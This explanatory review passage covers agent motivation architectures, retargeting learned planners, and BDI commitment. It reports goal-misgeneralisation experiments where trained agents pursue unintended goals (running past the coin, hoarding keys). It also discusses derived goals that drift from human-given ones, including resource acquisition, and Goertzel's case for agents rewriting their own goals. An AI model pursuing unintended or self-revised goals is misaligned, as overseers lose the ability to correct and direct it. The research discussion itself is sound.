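LIDA, another architecture modelled on the mind, takes a similar approach. In *Artificial Motivation for Cognitive Software Agents*, McCall, Franklin and colleagues (2020) base its motivation on feelings that operate throughout its cycle of perceiving and acting. Some of the mechanisms react quickly, like an alarm, while others support deliberation and planning. According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, this motivational part is in LIDA's conceptual model but not yet in its software.

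### MetaMo: goals and modulators as one state

Ruiting Lian and Ben Goertzel proposed a more abstract framework, MetaMo, in the proceedings of the AGI 2025 conference. It describes an agent's motivation at any moment as a member of

X = G × M

where G is the set of possible goal states and M is the set of possible modulator states. The multiplication sign means that each member of X is a pair. For the hospital robot, one such pair might combine goal weights of 0.7 for delivering and 0.3 for charging with an arousal of 0.2 and a resolution of 0.8.

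The state then changes according to

F = D ∘ Ψ

The small circle means that the agent applies Ψ first and D to the result. *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) describes Ψ as appraisal, in which the agent works out what the situation means for its motivational condition, and D as decision, in which it chooses what to do about it. If visitors fill the corridor, appraisal might raise the robot's resolution because the route now needs more care, and decision might then select a detour.

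The pair keeps goals and modulators in separate slots, so an engineer could read or edit one without the other. The robot's floor plan isn't in the pair, so MetaMo doesn't require a shared representation. Write access is less clear. F takes in one pair and returns another, so the mathematics allows a decision to change the goals, but whether it does depends on how someone defines D.

Two "overgoals" sit above the ordinary goals. Individuation favours keeping a coherent identity and staying within safe limits, while transcendence favours exploration and growth. Individuation also strengthens the modulators' cautious settings, and transcendence strengthens their exploratory ones. Lian and Goertzel add a contraction condition meant to stop small disturbances from growing over successive updates. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel,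 2024) proposes higher-level goals for a similar purpose.

### A conversational agent in ten stages

Mikeda and Goertzel combine OpenPsi and MetaMo in a design for agents that mainly talk. Such an agent's needs include competence, reducing uncertainty, staying on good terms with the user, behaving legitimately and caring for the user. It tries to keep each need within an acceptable range, because an agent that tried to maximise care might never leave the user alone.

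Each turn of the conversation goes through ten stages:

1. Perception: the agent encodes the user's message, the context and relevant memories.
2. Need estimation: it measures how far each need is from its band and calculates the urges.
3. Modulation: the needs and urges set six modulators.
4. Feeling: the agent summarises this state with a label such as "concern" or "curiosity".
5. Appraisal: it interprets the situation in the light of its modulators.
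6. Candidate generation: it lists possible actions, such as clarifying, empathising or staying silent.
7. Selection: it scores the actions and chooses one.
8. Execution: it carries out the action.
9. Evaluation: it compares the effect on its needs with what it expected, and learns from the difference.
10. Governing: it moves its motivational state part of the way towards a new target.

Modulation comes before appraisal so that the agent's state can affect how it interprets a message. If a user asks "are you sure?", a calm agent might take it as a request for a source, whereas one that has just made several mistakes might take it as a complaint. Because modulation is a separate stage, a developer can tell whether an odd reply came from the agent's state or from its reading of the message.

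In Mikeda and Goertzel's main example, a student opens a meditation session in distress. The needs for care, closeness and competence rise, as do arousal and resolution, and the feeling label is "concern". The agent considers actions including mirroring the student's words, empathising, guiding the student's breathing and saying nothing.

The agent scores each action against each of its goals and adds up the results. For each goal, it takes the geometric mean of the considerations in favour, multiplies this by (1 − d) for every discouragement d, and multiplies again by the goal's weight. Suppose that, for the goal of caring for the student, a breathing exercise gets 0.9 for being calming and 0.4 for suiting this student. The geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If either consideration were 0, the mean would also be 0, however high the other was. A discouragement of 0.5 would halve the 0.6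 to 0.3, and a discouragement of 1 would reduce it to 0.

Mikeda and Goertzel intend strong objections, especially about safety, to work almost as vetoes. But in their formula as written, a discouragement cancels only the contribution of the goal it is entered under. If someone enters a safety objection under "legitimacy" alone, the exercise still scores 0.6 for care. To veto the exercise, they would have to enter the same objection under every goal or add a separate check, such as the guard in GRACE.

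The agent scores actions in two ways, a fast one that responds to the most pressing need and a slow one that weighs all its goals. It then blends them:

preference = λ × fast + (1 − λ) × slow

The blend λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the fast method, and the slow method gets the rest. It rises with urgency and arousal, and falls when the situation is ambiguous or risky enough to need careful thought. Suppose λ is 0.3. The fast method assigns 0.7 to empathising alone and 0.3 to empathising and then guiding the breathing, while the slow method assigns them 0.2 and 0.8. The blended values are 0.35 and 0.65, so the agent empathises and then guides the breathing, as in the original example. In an emergency with λ at 0.9, the agent would only empathise.

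This is strong modulation, since the agent's needs determine how much it deliberates and how it reads the situation. Write access is limited. Mikeda and Goertzel stress that modulators "do not directly rewrite goals", and that needs determine what the agent pursues while modulators determine how. In practice, modulators also somewhat affect what the agent pursues, because the focus modulator controls how easily one active goal replaces another. The governor can also move the goal state gradually, for example by covering 20 per cent of the distance to the target each turn, so that a goal weight of 0.5 with a target of 0.9 becomes 0.58 after one turn.

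Mikeda and Goertzel report no test of the design. The student's session is an illustration, and so is a second example, in which a research assistant asks a question before it searches the literature. They call their work a synthesis with partial formalisation and list open problems, including how the agent should represent values and exactly how it should generate candidate actions. They also haven't shown that their scoring rule satisfies MetaMo's stability condition.

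### Preferences written as predictions

**Active inference**, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain the brain, couples goals to knowledge more closely than MicroPsi does. An active inference agent has a probabilistic model of what causes its observations. It encodes preferred outcomes in that model as prior probabilities, so it "expects" to be in the states it wants. It then acts to make its observations match those expectations.

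To choose between plans, the agent calculates the **expected free energy** of each plan π and prefers the lowest:

G(π) = − E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln Q(s | π)] − E[ln P(o | C)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, o is what the agent will observe, Q stands for its predictions, and C stands for its preferences. E is the average over the outcomes it predicts for the plan. The first term is the information the agent expects to gain about the state of the world. The second measures how well the predicted observations fit its preferences. (For a plan with several steps, the agent adds up the value of G for each step.)

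Suppose the hospital robot's preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to finishing its round with power and 0.01 to finishing with a flat battery. It can go straight to the ward or go to the charger first, and either way it will know at the end whether it has power.

| Plan | Chance of running flat | Cost from preferences | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the ward | 40% | 1.85 | 0.67 | 1.18 |
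| By way of the charger | 5% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The penalty is −ln 0.01 = 4.61 for finishing with a flat battery and −ln 0.99 = 0.01 for finishing with power, so the expected penalty for the direct route is (0.4 × 4.61) + (0.6 × 0.01) = 1.85. The robot would learn more from the direct route because it is less sure how that will end, but not enough to make up for the risk, so it goes to the charger.

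If the engineers set both preferences to 0.5, the robot no longer prefers to avoid a flat battery. The preference term is then 0.69 for both plans, and G becomes 0.02 for the direct route and 0.49 for the charger. The robot takes the direct route only because it is more informative. The planning formula includes curiosity, whereas a plain reward-maximising planner would need a separate bonus for exploring.

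In *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) compared active inference with **control as inference**, which also treats planning as a problem in probability. In control as inference, the model of the world stays unbiased. The designer adds a variable to it for whether the action was optimal, and sets that variable's probability according to the reward. The agent assumes that it acted optimally and infers which actions it must have taken. Millidge and colleagues concluded that the frameworks differ mainly in where value enters. Active inference puts it into the agent's prior expectations, while control as inference keeps it in the added variable, outside the description of the world.

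This invites the objection that active inference blurs belief and desire. Evidence should affect the two differently. A sign that the train is on time should change a person's belief that she will be late, but not a desire to be late. If the robot's confidence that it will have power were the same as its wish to have power, it might misread its gauge or see no reason to charge.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) answered a version of this worry in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*. They accepted that the mathematics has no term called "desire", but argued that models of decision-making contain terms that function as desires, encoding both what an agent wants and how strongly. The robot, for example, used one distribution to predict a 40 per cent chance of running flat and another to express how unwelcome that would be, and the second didn't distort the first. Smith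 and colleagues distinguished such models from active inference accounts of movement, in which a prediction about an arm's position drives the muscles directly. They said those accounts need not involve a desire at all.

The reply is convincing for planners like the robot's, but it also means that their goals and predictions are less integrated than they first appear. Both are probabilities in one model, but a programmer can usually keep the preferences in a separate table and edit them without changing the floor plan. In the basic version, planning doesn't change that table, so the agent can't edit its own preferences. Some extended versions let agents learn preferences from what they often observe, so a robot that was regularly late could come to prefer being late.

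### Goals that come from other goals

NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System that the computer scientist Pei Wang has developed since the 1980s, can change its goals as a normal part of reasoning. It stores beliefs and goals as statements in one language and reasons about both with related rules. It has to work with too little knowledge and computing time, and to accept new tasks at any moment.

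Suppose the hospital robot runs on NARS and a nurse gives it the goal "the insulin is at ward 6". The robot derives the goals of taking the lift and being in the lobby, which an ordinary planner would also produce as subgoals. But in NARS, each derived goal is a separate item in memory with its own degree of desire and its own priority for processing.

A derived goal can therefore remain after the goal it came from is dropped. If the pharmacy cancels the insulin, the goal of being in the lobby doesn't disappear automatically. It may fade as NARS gradually forgets items it doesn't use, or other reasoning may keep it active, perhaps because the lobby has proved useful for several deliveries. Wang (2012), in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, holds that a system with limited resources can't keep a complete record of how it derived its goals, so the index that Beaudoin and Sloman suggested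 would have gaps.

He also argues that such a system can't consider all its goals each time it makes a decision, and that derived goals may contradict the ones people supplied. For example, the robot might learn that quiet corridors lead to punctual deliveries and adopt using them as a goal. If the only quiet corridor is then the long way round, pursuing that goal would delay the delivery. A system with perfect knowledge would have foreseen this exception.

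Wang's argument mostly supports the view that such inconsistencies are unavoidable rather than desirable. When the system derives a goal, it doesn't know enough to foresee all the consequences, so some conflicts will turn up later. He adds that the change isn't necessarily bad, since human nature grew out of animal nature and departed from it. He thinks designers should aim to stop dangerous derived goals, such as acquiring resources, from becoming dominant rather than from forming.

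The robot does more than produce subgoals, because the goals it derives can compete with the old ones on roughly equal terms. It still can't choose goals freely, since every new goal must trace back to goals that people entered, even if the system has lost the record of that connection.

### What proponents say in its favour

Proponents first argue that no agent has enough computation to examine every route, memory and consequence, so it has to concentrate on what matters, and its needs are the best guide to that. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) argues more broadly that general intelligence on realistic hardware depends on "cognitive synergy", in which different kinds of learning and reasoning share intermediate results and help each other when one gets stuck. That requires a common representation that all of them can read and change.

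The argument supports modulation well. A separate planner could receive a deadline along with its goal, which might be enough for the low battery. In MicroPsi, an urge also affects which memories the planner retrieves as it works. To copy that, a separate planner would need continuous updates on all the agent's needs, so its interface would no longer be narrow. Experiments are needed to measure how much planning would improve as a result.

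Synergy is an argument for letting reasoning, learning and memory share their knowledge, but it doesn't show that the agent's final goals should be in the same store and open to the same changes. Goertzel thinks they should be. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, he objects to the usual assumption that a goal is separate from the system pursuing it. He prefers to treat the reward function as part of the agent's knowledge, which the agent can refine by thinking, because a fixed reward function builds in assumptions that may not suit new situations. An agent that could rewrite its goals this extensively would need some standard for judging whether a revision was an improvement. Goertzel suggests individuation and self-transcendence, which later became MetaMo's overgoals, but both leave a great deal open to interpretation.

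The other main argument for coupling is that an agent has to balance many needs at once. A single fixed goal would handle this badly, and MicroPsi's needs and thresholds are a plausible way to do it. But CLARION also balances competing drives, using a separate subsystem before the agent works out what to do. Having many needs is therefore a reason to build a good goal-setting process, whether or not it is closely coupled to the planner. The case for coupling is stronger when needs change during planning. For example, a robot may have to cut its search short because its battery is draining faster than expected. Even then, a separate process could interrupt the planner, as Simon proposed.

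Goertzel has also argued that a goal stored on its own isn't fully the agent's. In *Goals That Grow Back*, written at the AGI-26 conference in 2026, he imagines deleting the sentence that states an agent's goal. Most current systems would stop pursuing the goal. An honest person who lost the explicit goal of honesty would still notice lies, feel uneasy about evading a question and remember the harm past lies had done, and the goal would probably grow back. He wants artificial agents to hold goals this way, through links across their memory, and he believes his group's OmegaClaw agents already do to some extent. He bases this on how their memory guides their actions, but the experiments to measure it haven't been run yet. AI researcher Richard Loosemore also favours spreading motivation through the whole system, but mainly because he thinks it would make the system safer.

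## Can one planner serve any goal equally well?

If an agent's goals are separate from its planner, people should be able to give the planner a new goal without retraining it, which researchers call **retargeting**. Retargeting is simplest for a planner that works out every plan from scratch with its world model. But such a planner is slow, so most agents save time by storing the results of earlier planning or training, and those results often depend on the goals the agent had at the time.

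### Storing predictions instead of values

The hospital robot's value function went out of date in this way when the engineers stopped penalising lateness. **Successor features** avoid the problem by storing predictions of what will happen separately from what each outcome is worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method from an earlier idea of Peter Dayan's. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

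r(s) = φ(s)·w

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and w lists how much each feature is worth. The dot means that the agent multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The agent then learns ψ(s), the total amount of each feature it can expect from state s onwards, and calculates

V(s) = ψ(s)·w

The robot's features could be parcels delivered, minutes of lateness and flat batteries, with weights of 10, −1 and −100. With a nearly empty battery, it expects to deliver three parcels, each five minutes late, so ψ is (3, 15, 0) and the value is 30 − 15 + 0 = 15. If the engineers change the weight on lateness to 0, the robot can immediately calculate the new value, 30.

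Barreto and colleagues compare the weights, w, to an animal's changing taste for food and water as it becomes hungry or thirsty. A set of needs like MicroPsi's could therefore adjust w from moment to moment without changing the predictions.

However, the split is exact only for a fixed **policy**, a rule for choosing an action in each state. The 15 minutes of lateness in ψ come from the robot's policy of charging first. If the engineers raise the penalty to 10 points a minute, the robot correctly calculates that charging first is now worth 30 − 150 = −120. But dropping off one parcel on the way to the charger might now be better, and ψ has no prediction for that plan.

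*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) illustrates this with two small tasks that differ only in their rewards. The best policy always takes action a in the first task, but takes action b in one state of the second. This difference gives the policies different successor features, so an agent that moves from the first task to the second can use its old predictions only as a starting point for learning new ones.

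### Reusing old policies

An agent can partly get around this by storing several policies, each with its own ψ. Given new weights, it scores every stored policy at each step and takes the action specified by the highest-scoring one, so it can switch policies along the way.

Suppose the robot is in a straight corridor at position 0. Ward A is two steps to the left, at −2, and ward B is three steps to the right, at +3. The robot can visit both, and each pays once: 1 point for A and 1.2 for B. Each step before a payment multiplies its value by 0.9. The features are the first arrival at A and the first arrival at B, and the robot has stored only the first two policies in this table:

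| Policy | ψ for A | ψ for B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.810 | 0 | 0.810 |
| Go to B | 0 | 0.729 | 0.875 |
| A, then B | 0.810 | 0.478 | 1.384 |
| B, then A | 0.430 | 0.729 | 1.305 |

"Go to B" scores higher than "go to A", so the robot goes to B first. It then walks back the whole length of the corridor to collect the remaining reward at A, for a total of 1.305. A planner that started from scratch would compare complete routes and visit A first, for a total of 1.384. The robot chose wrongly because its prediction for "go to A" stops at A and leaves out the trip to B afterwards.

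This happens only with some weights. If the reward at A is still 1, an agent that reuses the stored policies goes to B first whenever the reward at B is above about 1.11, but going to B first is best only when that reward is above about 1.51. The agent makes the right decision when B's reward is outside the range between those two values.

Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact predictions, combining policies in this way never does worse than any one of them. They also put a limit on how far the result can fall short of the best possible policy:

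loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) × φₘₐₓ × distance

γ is the discount factor, φₘₐₓ is the size of the largest set of features, and the distance is between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy. In the corridor, "go to B" is optimal for weights of (0, 1.2), a distance of 1 from the new weights of (1, 1.2). The limit is therefore 2 / 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 20. The actual loss is 0.079 and the two rewards total 2.2, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful here. It becomes useful when the new goal is very close to an old one.

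Reuse worked much better in experiments than one would expect from this limit. Barreto and colleagues had a simulated agent collect objects in four rooms. They changed the rewards for three classes of object every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks. The agent's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of ordinary learning. In a second test, a simulated robot arm practised reaching 4 of 12 targets and also got better at reaching the other 8.

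Storing more policies would help, but the number needed to cover every possible set of weights often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, reduce that number by adding a learned controller that can change the weights from one state to the next. In the corridor, the controller could give weight only to A until the robot arrives there, and then only to B, so the robot would earn 1.384 with the two policies it already has. Alegre and colleagues proved that their method finds a set of policies sufficient for any weighted sum of the features. But the controller has to learn which temporary weights suit each overall goal, so it now does some of the goal-specific planning.

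### Preparing for every goal in advance

In 2021, Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed a method meant to prepare an agent for any reward function. A backward network helps convert a reward function into a short list of numbers, z, and a forward network predicts what will happen if the agent follows the best policy for that z. These predictions change with the goal, whereas each ψ in the table belongs to one policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates the original theorem that if both networks are exact, the agent's policy is optimal for any bounded reward. So, in theory, one planner can serve every ordinary goal equally well.

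Real networks are limited in size, and a short list of numbers can't describe every reward function. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, studied a related method that describes rewards as sums of patterns over the map. The first patterns change slowly from place to place, and later ones add finer detail. A few patterns can describe a smooth goal, such as being near the pharmacy. A goal that distinguishes one door from the next needs many more, and Chandrasekar and Machado conclude that "no fixed basis suffices for all reward functions". In a small four-room world, they approximated one goal with five patterns, and the resulting policy never reached it. A controller that ran three of the agent's behaviours in turn, for six steps each, found a nearly optimal route, but it had to be trained for that goal.

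Touati and Ollivier's method has another limitation. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) found that it did poorly on simulated walking robots that had to balance up to five objectives, such as speed and energy use. They suggest this is because an agent exploring without a goal spends too little time in the states that matter for the goals it later receives. They then guided the agent's exploration with combinations of the objectives and added training on the actual rewards. With the same 3 million steps of experience, the new version beat the original in nearly every direct comparison.

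The improved agent was still fairly easy to retarget. Chen and colleagues trained it on only a few combinations of objectives, and it did almost as well on the rest, while two leading alternatives became noticeably worse. It could also take on an extra objective, such as jumping height, without more training. Letting likely goals influence what an agent learns therefore seems useful, even if the goal remains a separate input when the agent acts. For example, a hospital robot that has never had a reason to visit the basement will plan badly there, even if its goals are cleanly separated from its planner.

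### Shortcuts in search

An agent that plans afresh for each goal avoids the mistake in the corridor, but it may have to consider a huge number of possibilities. To save computation, planners use **heuristics**, which are rules or estimates that tell them where to look first. (Modulation, in designs like MicroPsi, also saves computation by narrowing the search.)

Suppose the robot is on an open grid and can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step. There are 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps, or 841 within 20 steps. If its destination is 20 cells due north, a search that spreads evenly in every direction may examine all 841 before it finds a route.

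A standard method called A* search is much faster. It always explores the cell with the lowest total

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps taken to get there and h is an estimate of the number remaining. If h is the distance to the destination in grid steps, f is 20 for every cell on the straight line north and at least 22 for any other cell. The search examines only the 21 cells on the line.

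Suppose the hospital moves the destination to a point 20 cells due east. If the robot still uses distances to the old destination, its search will keep favouring cells to the north. It must then examine at least 1,541 cells before reaching the new destination, nearly twice as many as with no heuristic. If it recalculates h for the new destination, it again needs to examine only 21 cells. So how well a planner adapts to a new goal depends greatly on whether its heuristic can change with the goal.

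### Retargeting a learned search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposes retargeting a search process that a neural network has learned. People would first find the network's internal concept of what they want, such as the user's intention. They would then find the part of the network that searches for plans and set that concept as its target. The proposal assumes that the network has such a concept and that its search accepts different targets. Wentworth accepts that either assumption could be false, and that people would still have to choose a good target.

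Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the assumption about search was probably false. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ calculations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would be in proposing good ones, and changing how it chooses between them might have little effect. For instance, if the hospital robot's network only ever proposes delivery routes, telling it to inspect the basement will make it pick the delivery route that covers the most of the basement.

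Shah also argued that powerful search needs heuristics tailored to its setting and goal. To retarget an A* search, people would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and he saw no clear way to do that. He asked why training wouldn't build goal-specific shortcuts into a network that searched for the same goal throughout.

Wentworth replied that a search can produce heuristics by itself. In a maze, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit, which is easy to recalculate for any exit. In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he argued that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should start by looking for free time whether she is planning a shopping trip, a workout or a holiday.

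He also pointed out that searches call themselves to solve smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a search might first look for a route to San Francisco. Even a network with only one final goal would therefore benefit from a search that accepts many targets. People would need to replace only the outermost target, and the search could keep choosing its own subgoals.

Shah agreed that a network could work like this, and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in that case. But he expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with search playing a smaller part.

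Wentworth and Shah also disagreed about people. Wentworth described a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. This suggests that people have a planner that can work on almost any task. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult by editing their brain. Wentworth thought it was possible, though the result would be very unlike a normal person, since people mostly act from habit. The colleague's work is good evidence that people can adopt a wide range of subgoals, but weaker evidence about final goals, because he presumably had the same reasons for doing his job throughout.

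Another reader gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with detailed knowledge of which positions tend to lead to a win. If someone gave it a different goal involving its pawns, its search would still work, but its judgement of positions and its tables of solved endgames would be mostly useless. The reader expected learned agents to have similar specialised knowledge, and so to be much worse at goals they weren't trained for. Others replied that a general agent has to handle unfamiliar tasks, so it can't rely entirely on such knowledge. That's true, but an agent can be general and still be much better at some goals than at others.

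Wentworth had a further reason to expect retargetable search in trained networks. Training tends to favour compact solutions, and one general search takes up less of a network than many separate skills. Ivan Vendrov, a reader, doubted that this explains how current networks generalise. He argued that if large language models had found such compact solutions, developers should be able to shrink them by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of only about 2 before performance fell sharply. A third reader questioned whether the compactness argument implies so much shrinkage.

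Users can now retarget a language model by changing its prompt. Shah acknowledged this in a later discussion but still doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would contain an explicit goal that people could find and replace. Prompting shows that a network can follow many instructions, but not how it represents them or whether they override everything else it has learned to pursue.

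### Networks that learn a different goal

In experiments, small game-playing networks sometimes kept their skills in a new situation but appeared to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call this **goal misgeneralisation**. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described several cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to dodge monsters and lava to reach a coin. Collecting the coin was the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, so an agent aiming for the coin would have behaved the same as one aiming for the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end.

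The problem was where the coin appeared in training, not the amount of training. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained its standard agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, and the agent could still learn the wrong goal because the coin was at the right of every level. When Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread evenly across the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

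Langosco and colleagues found the same problem in a maze. They trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent still went to the corner. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests but got a reward only for the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test reversed that ratio, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

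The keys had been a subgoal, but the agent now behaved as if they were a goal in themselves, like a hospital robot that keeps going to the lift lobby after the pharmacy has cancelled the delivery. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests training methods on a version of this game. Levels with 10 keys and 3 chests usually distinguish an agent whose only goal is chests from one that also treats keys as a goal, but levels with 3 keys and 10 chests barely do.

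These results don't show whether the networks contained a separable goal. The CoinRun agent might have had a planner aimed at the end of the level, or it might have learned a habit of moving right whenever that was safe. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look inside the network and change something.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues did this with one of the maze networks, which had been trained with the cheese in a small area at the top right. They found 11 channels, or sets of internal signals, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these signals, they could often send the agent towards a place they chose, even with no cheese there. The goal was therefore only partly retargetable. Information about the cheese's location was spread over several channels, and the network also had other goals, such as going to the top right, that applied in different situations.

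### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so the player has to plan ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in world model or search procedure. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal signals could predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would push a box off it. The network formed these plans before acting, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering them.

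Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out more of the mechanism in another 2025 study of a Sokoban network. The network extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The strength of a signal helps determine which path survives, so the same signals hold both the plan and an estimate of its quality. The network learned this form of shared representation in training, without anyone designing it.

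Both studies are good evidence that a network can learn to plan. But the agent's final goal was always to get the boxes onto the targets, and changing a planned path didn't change that goal. To test retargeting, researchers would have to find a signal that makes the agent do something else with the boxes, such as lining them up against a wall, and check that it could still plan well for the new goal.

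### Changing a planned rhyme

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a planned target inside a language model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Signals for "rabbit" were already active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed them and added signals for "green", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) calls the timing the strongest evidence for planning in this experiment, because the intervention worked only at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

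Later studies of open models gave mixed results. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen changed rhyme signals in models from the Qwen3 family. This altered the words leading up to the rhyme more than random variation did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion. *What's the plan?* (2026) reported evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. It tested answers to questions as well as rhymes, and looked for earlier words that prepare for a planned one, such as "an" before a noun starting with a vowel.

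Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether the models use this information. They could read the coming rhyme from the signals at the line break in all three model families they studied, and more clearly in larger models. But changing those signals affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models kept using the rhyme word in the first line. Similarly, a hospital robot could have the insulin's destination in its memory but steer by the label on the parcel, so editing the memory would not change where it goes.

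*Planning or Improvisation?* then tried steering open models while they wrote a whole line. The added word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. Steering never redirected the rhyme under any of six ways of counting. This is strong evidence that steering those signals affected the next word rather than a plan for the line. It doesn't rule out planning, because the method targeted signals that cause a model to write a particular word, and a plan might take another form.

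### A target for one task or a goal for everything

Even the successful rhyme experiment changed only a subgoal. It replaced "rabbit" with "green", which is like making the hospital robot use lift C instead of lift B. The model was still trying to write a rhyming couplet, presumably because a user had asked for one.

Changing a goal that governs all of an agent's behaviour would have much wider effects than changing its target for one task. Suppose engineers found a part of a robot's network that represents "deliver parcels" and replaced it with "collect laundry". The robot should then choose different rooms, charge in time for laundry rounds, and give way to a parcel robot with a more urgent delivery. It should do this even in parts of the building where the engineers had never tested the change, and it should navigate as well as before. If it collected laundry on one floor but went back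 to delivering parcels on the next, the engineers would have changed its target for one task and left its overall goal in place.

None of these experiments included such a test. The maze study came closest, because the researchers could change the agent's target location. But the agent had only one kind of task, and its other tendencies still affected where it went. A language model has far more tasks, and its overall goals, if it has any, may be spread across many signals, each active in only some tasks.

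## How well have built agents kept to their goals?

An engineer who gives an agent a new goal also needs the agent to stick to it, and has to choose how firmly it should. An agent may finish nothing if it reconsiders its goals all the time, but if it never reconsiders them, it will finish jobs that have become pointless.

### Intentions as a limit on deliberation

The **belief-desire-intention** (BDI) architecture stores an agent's decisions separately from its beliefs and desires. Beliefs describe the world, desires are outcomes the agent favours, and intentions are the desires it has committed to. If the hospital robot has insulin, lunch and post to deliver, all three deliveries are desires. Once it decides to take the insulin first, that delivery is also an intention.

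Bratman treated intentions separately because no one has time to weigh every option at every moment. An intention settles one question, so the agent can move on to the next, such as which lift to take. It also rules out options that conflict with it. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this idea into a design for artificial agents. A filter discards new options that conflict with the agent's current plans, and an override lets through the few that look important enough to justify reconsidering those plans. For example, the robot would ignore a request to collect post from the far wing while carrying insulin, but would stop to consider an urgent call for a defibrillator.

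Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who gave BDI agents a formal logic in 1991, distinguished three kinds of commitment:

- blind: the agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it;
- single-minded: it also drops the intention if it comes to believe that success is impossible;
- open-minded: it keeps the intention only while the outcome is still one of its goals.

If ward 6 closes for cleaning, a blindly committed robot waits at the door with the insulin, while single-minded and open-minded robots give up. If the pharmacy cancels the order, only the open-minded robot turns round, because the others keep going while the delivery is still possible.

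Under single-minded commitment, a failed search for a route can end a robot's intention to make a delivery. This looks like write access, although the robot can keep the desire to make the delivery and take it up again when the ward reopens.

BDI doesn't specify where an agent's desires come from. Mikeda and Goertzel object that it also doesn't explain how desires gain or lose strength, or how an agent's way of thinking should change with its situation.

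### Bold and cautious agents

Researchers studied the value of commitment in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette made both the environment and the agent adjustable (*Introducing the Tileworld*, 1990) because they expected the best way to control an agent's reasoning to depend on its environment.

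Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones wasted time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, the cautious agents did better, because they noticed sooner that the hole they were heading for had vanished or a better one had appeared. They lost this advantage as planning took longer.

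A hospital round shows why planning time matters so much. Suppose the robot must travel ten corridors, each taking 30 seconds. If planning takes 1 second, a bold robot finishes in 301 seconds and a cautious one, which plans before each corridor, in 310. If planning takes 30 seconds, the bold robot needs 330 seconds and the cautious one needs 600.

Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that replanned when their target hole disappeared, and this improved their scores. This behavior is close to single-minded commitment. Such an agent spends much less time reconsidering than a cautious one, because it reconsiders only when something happens to its goal.

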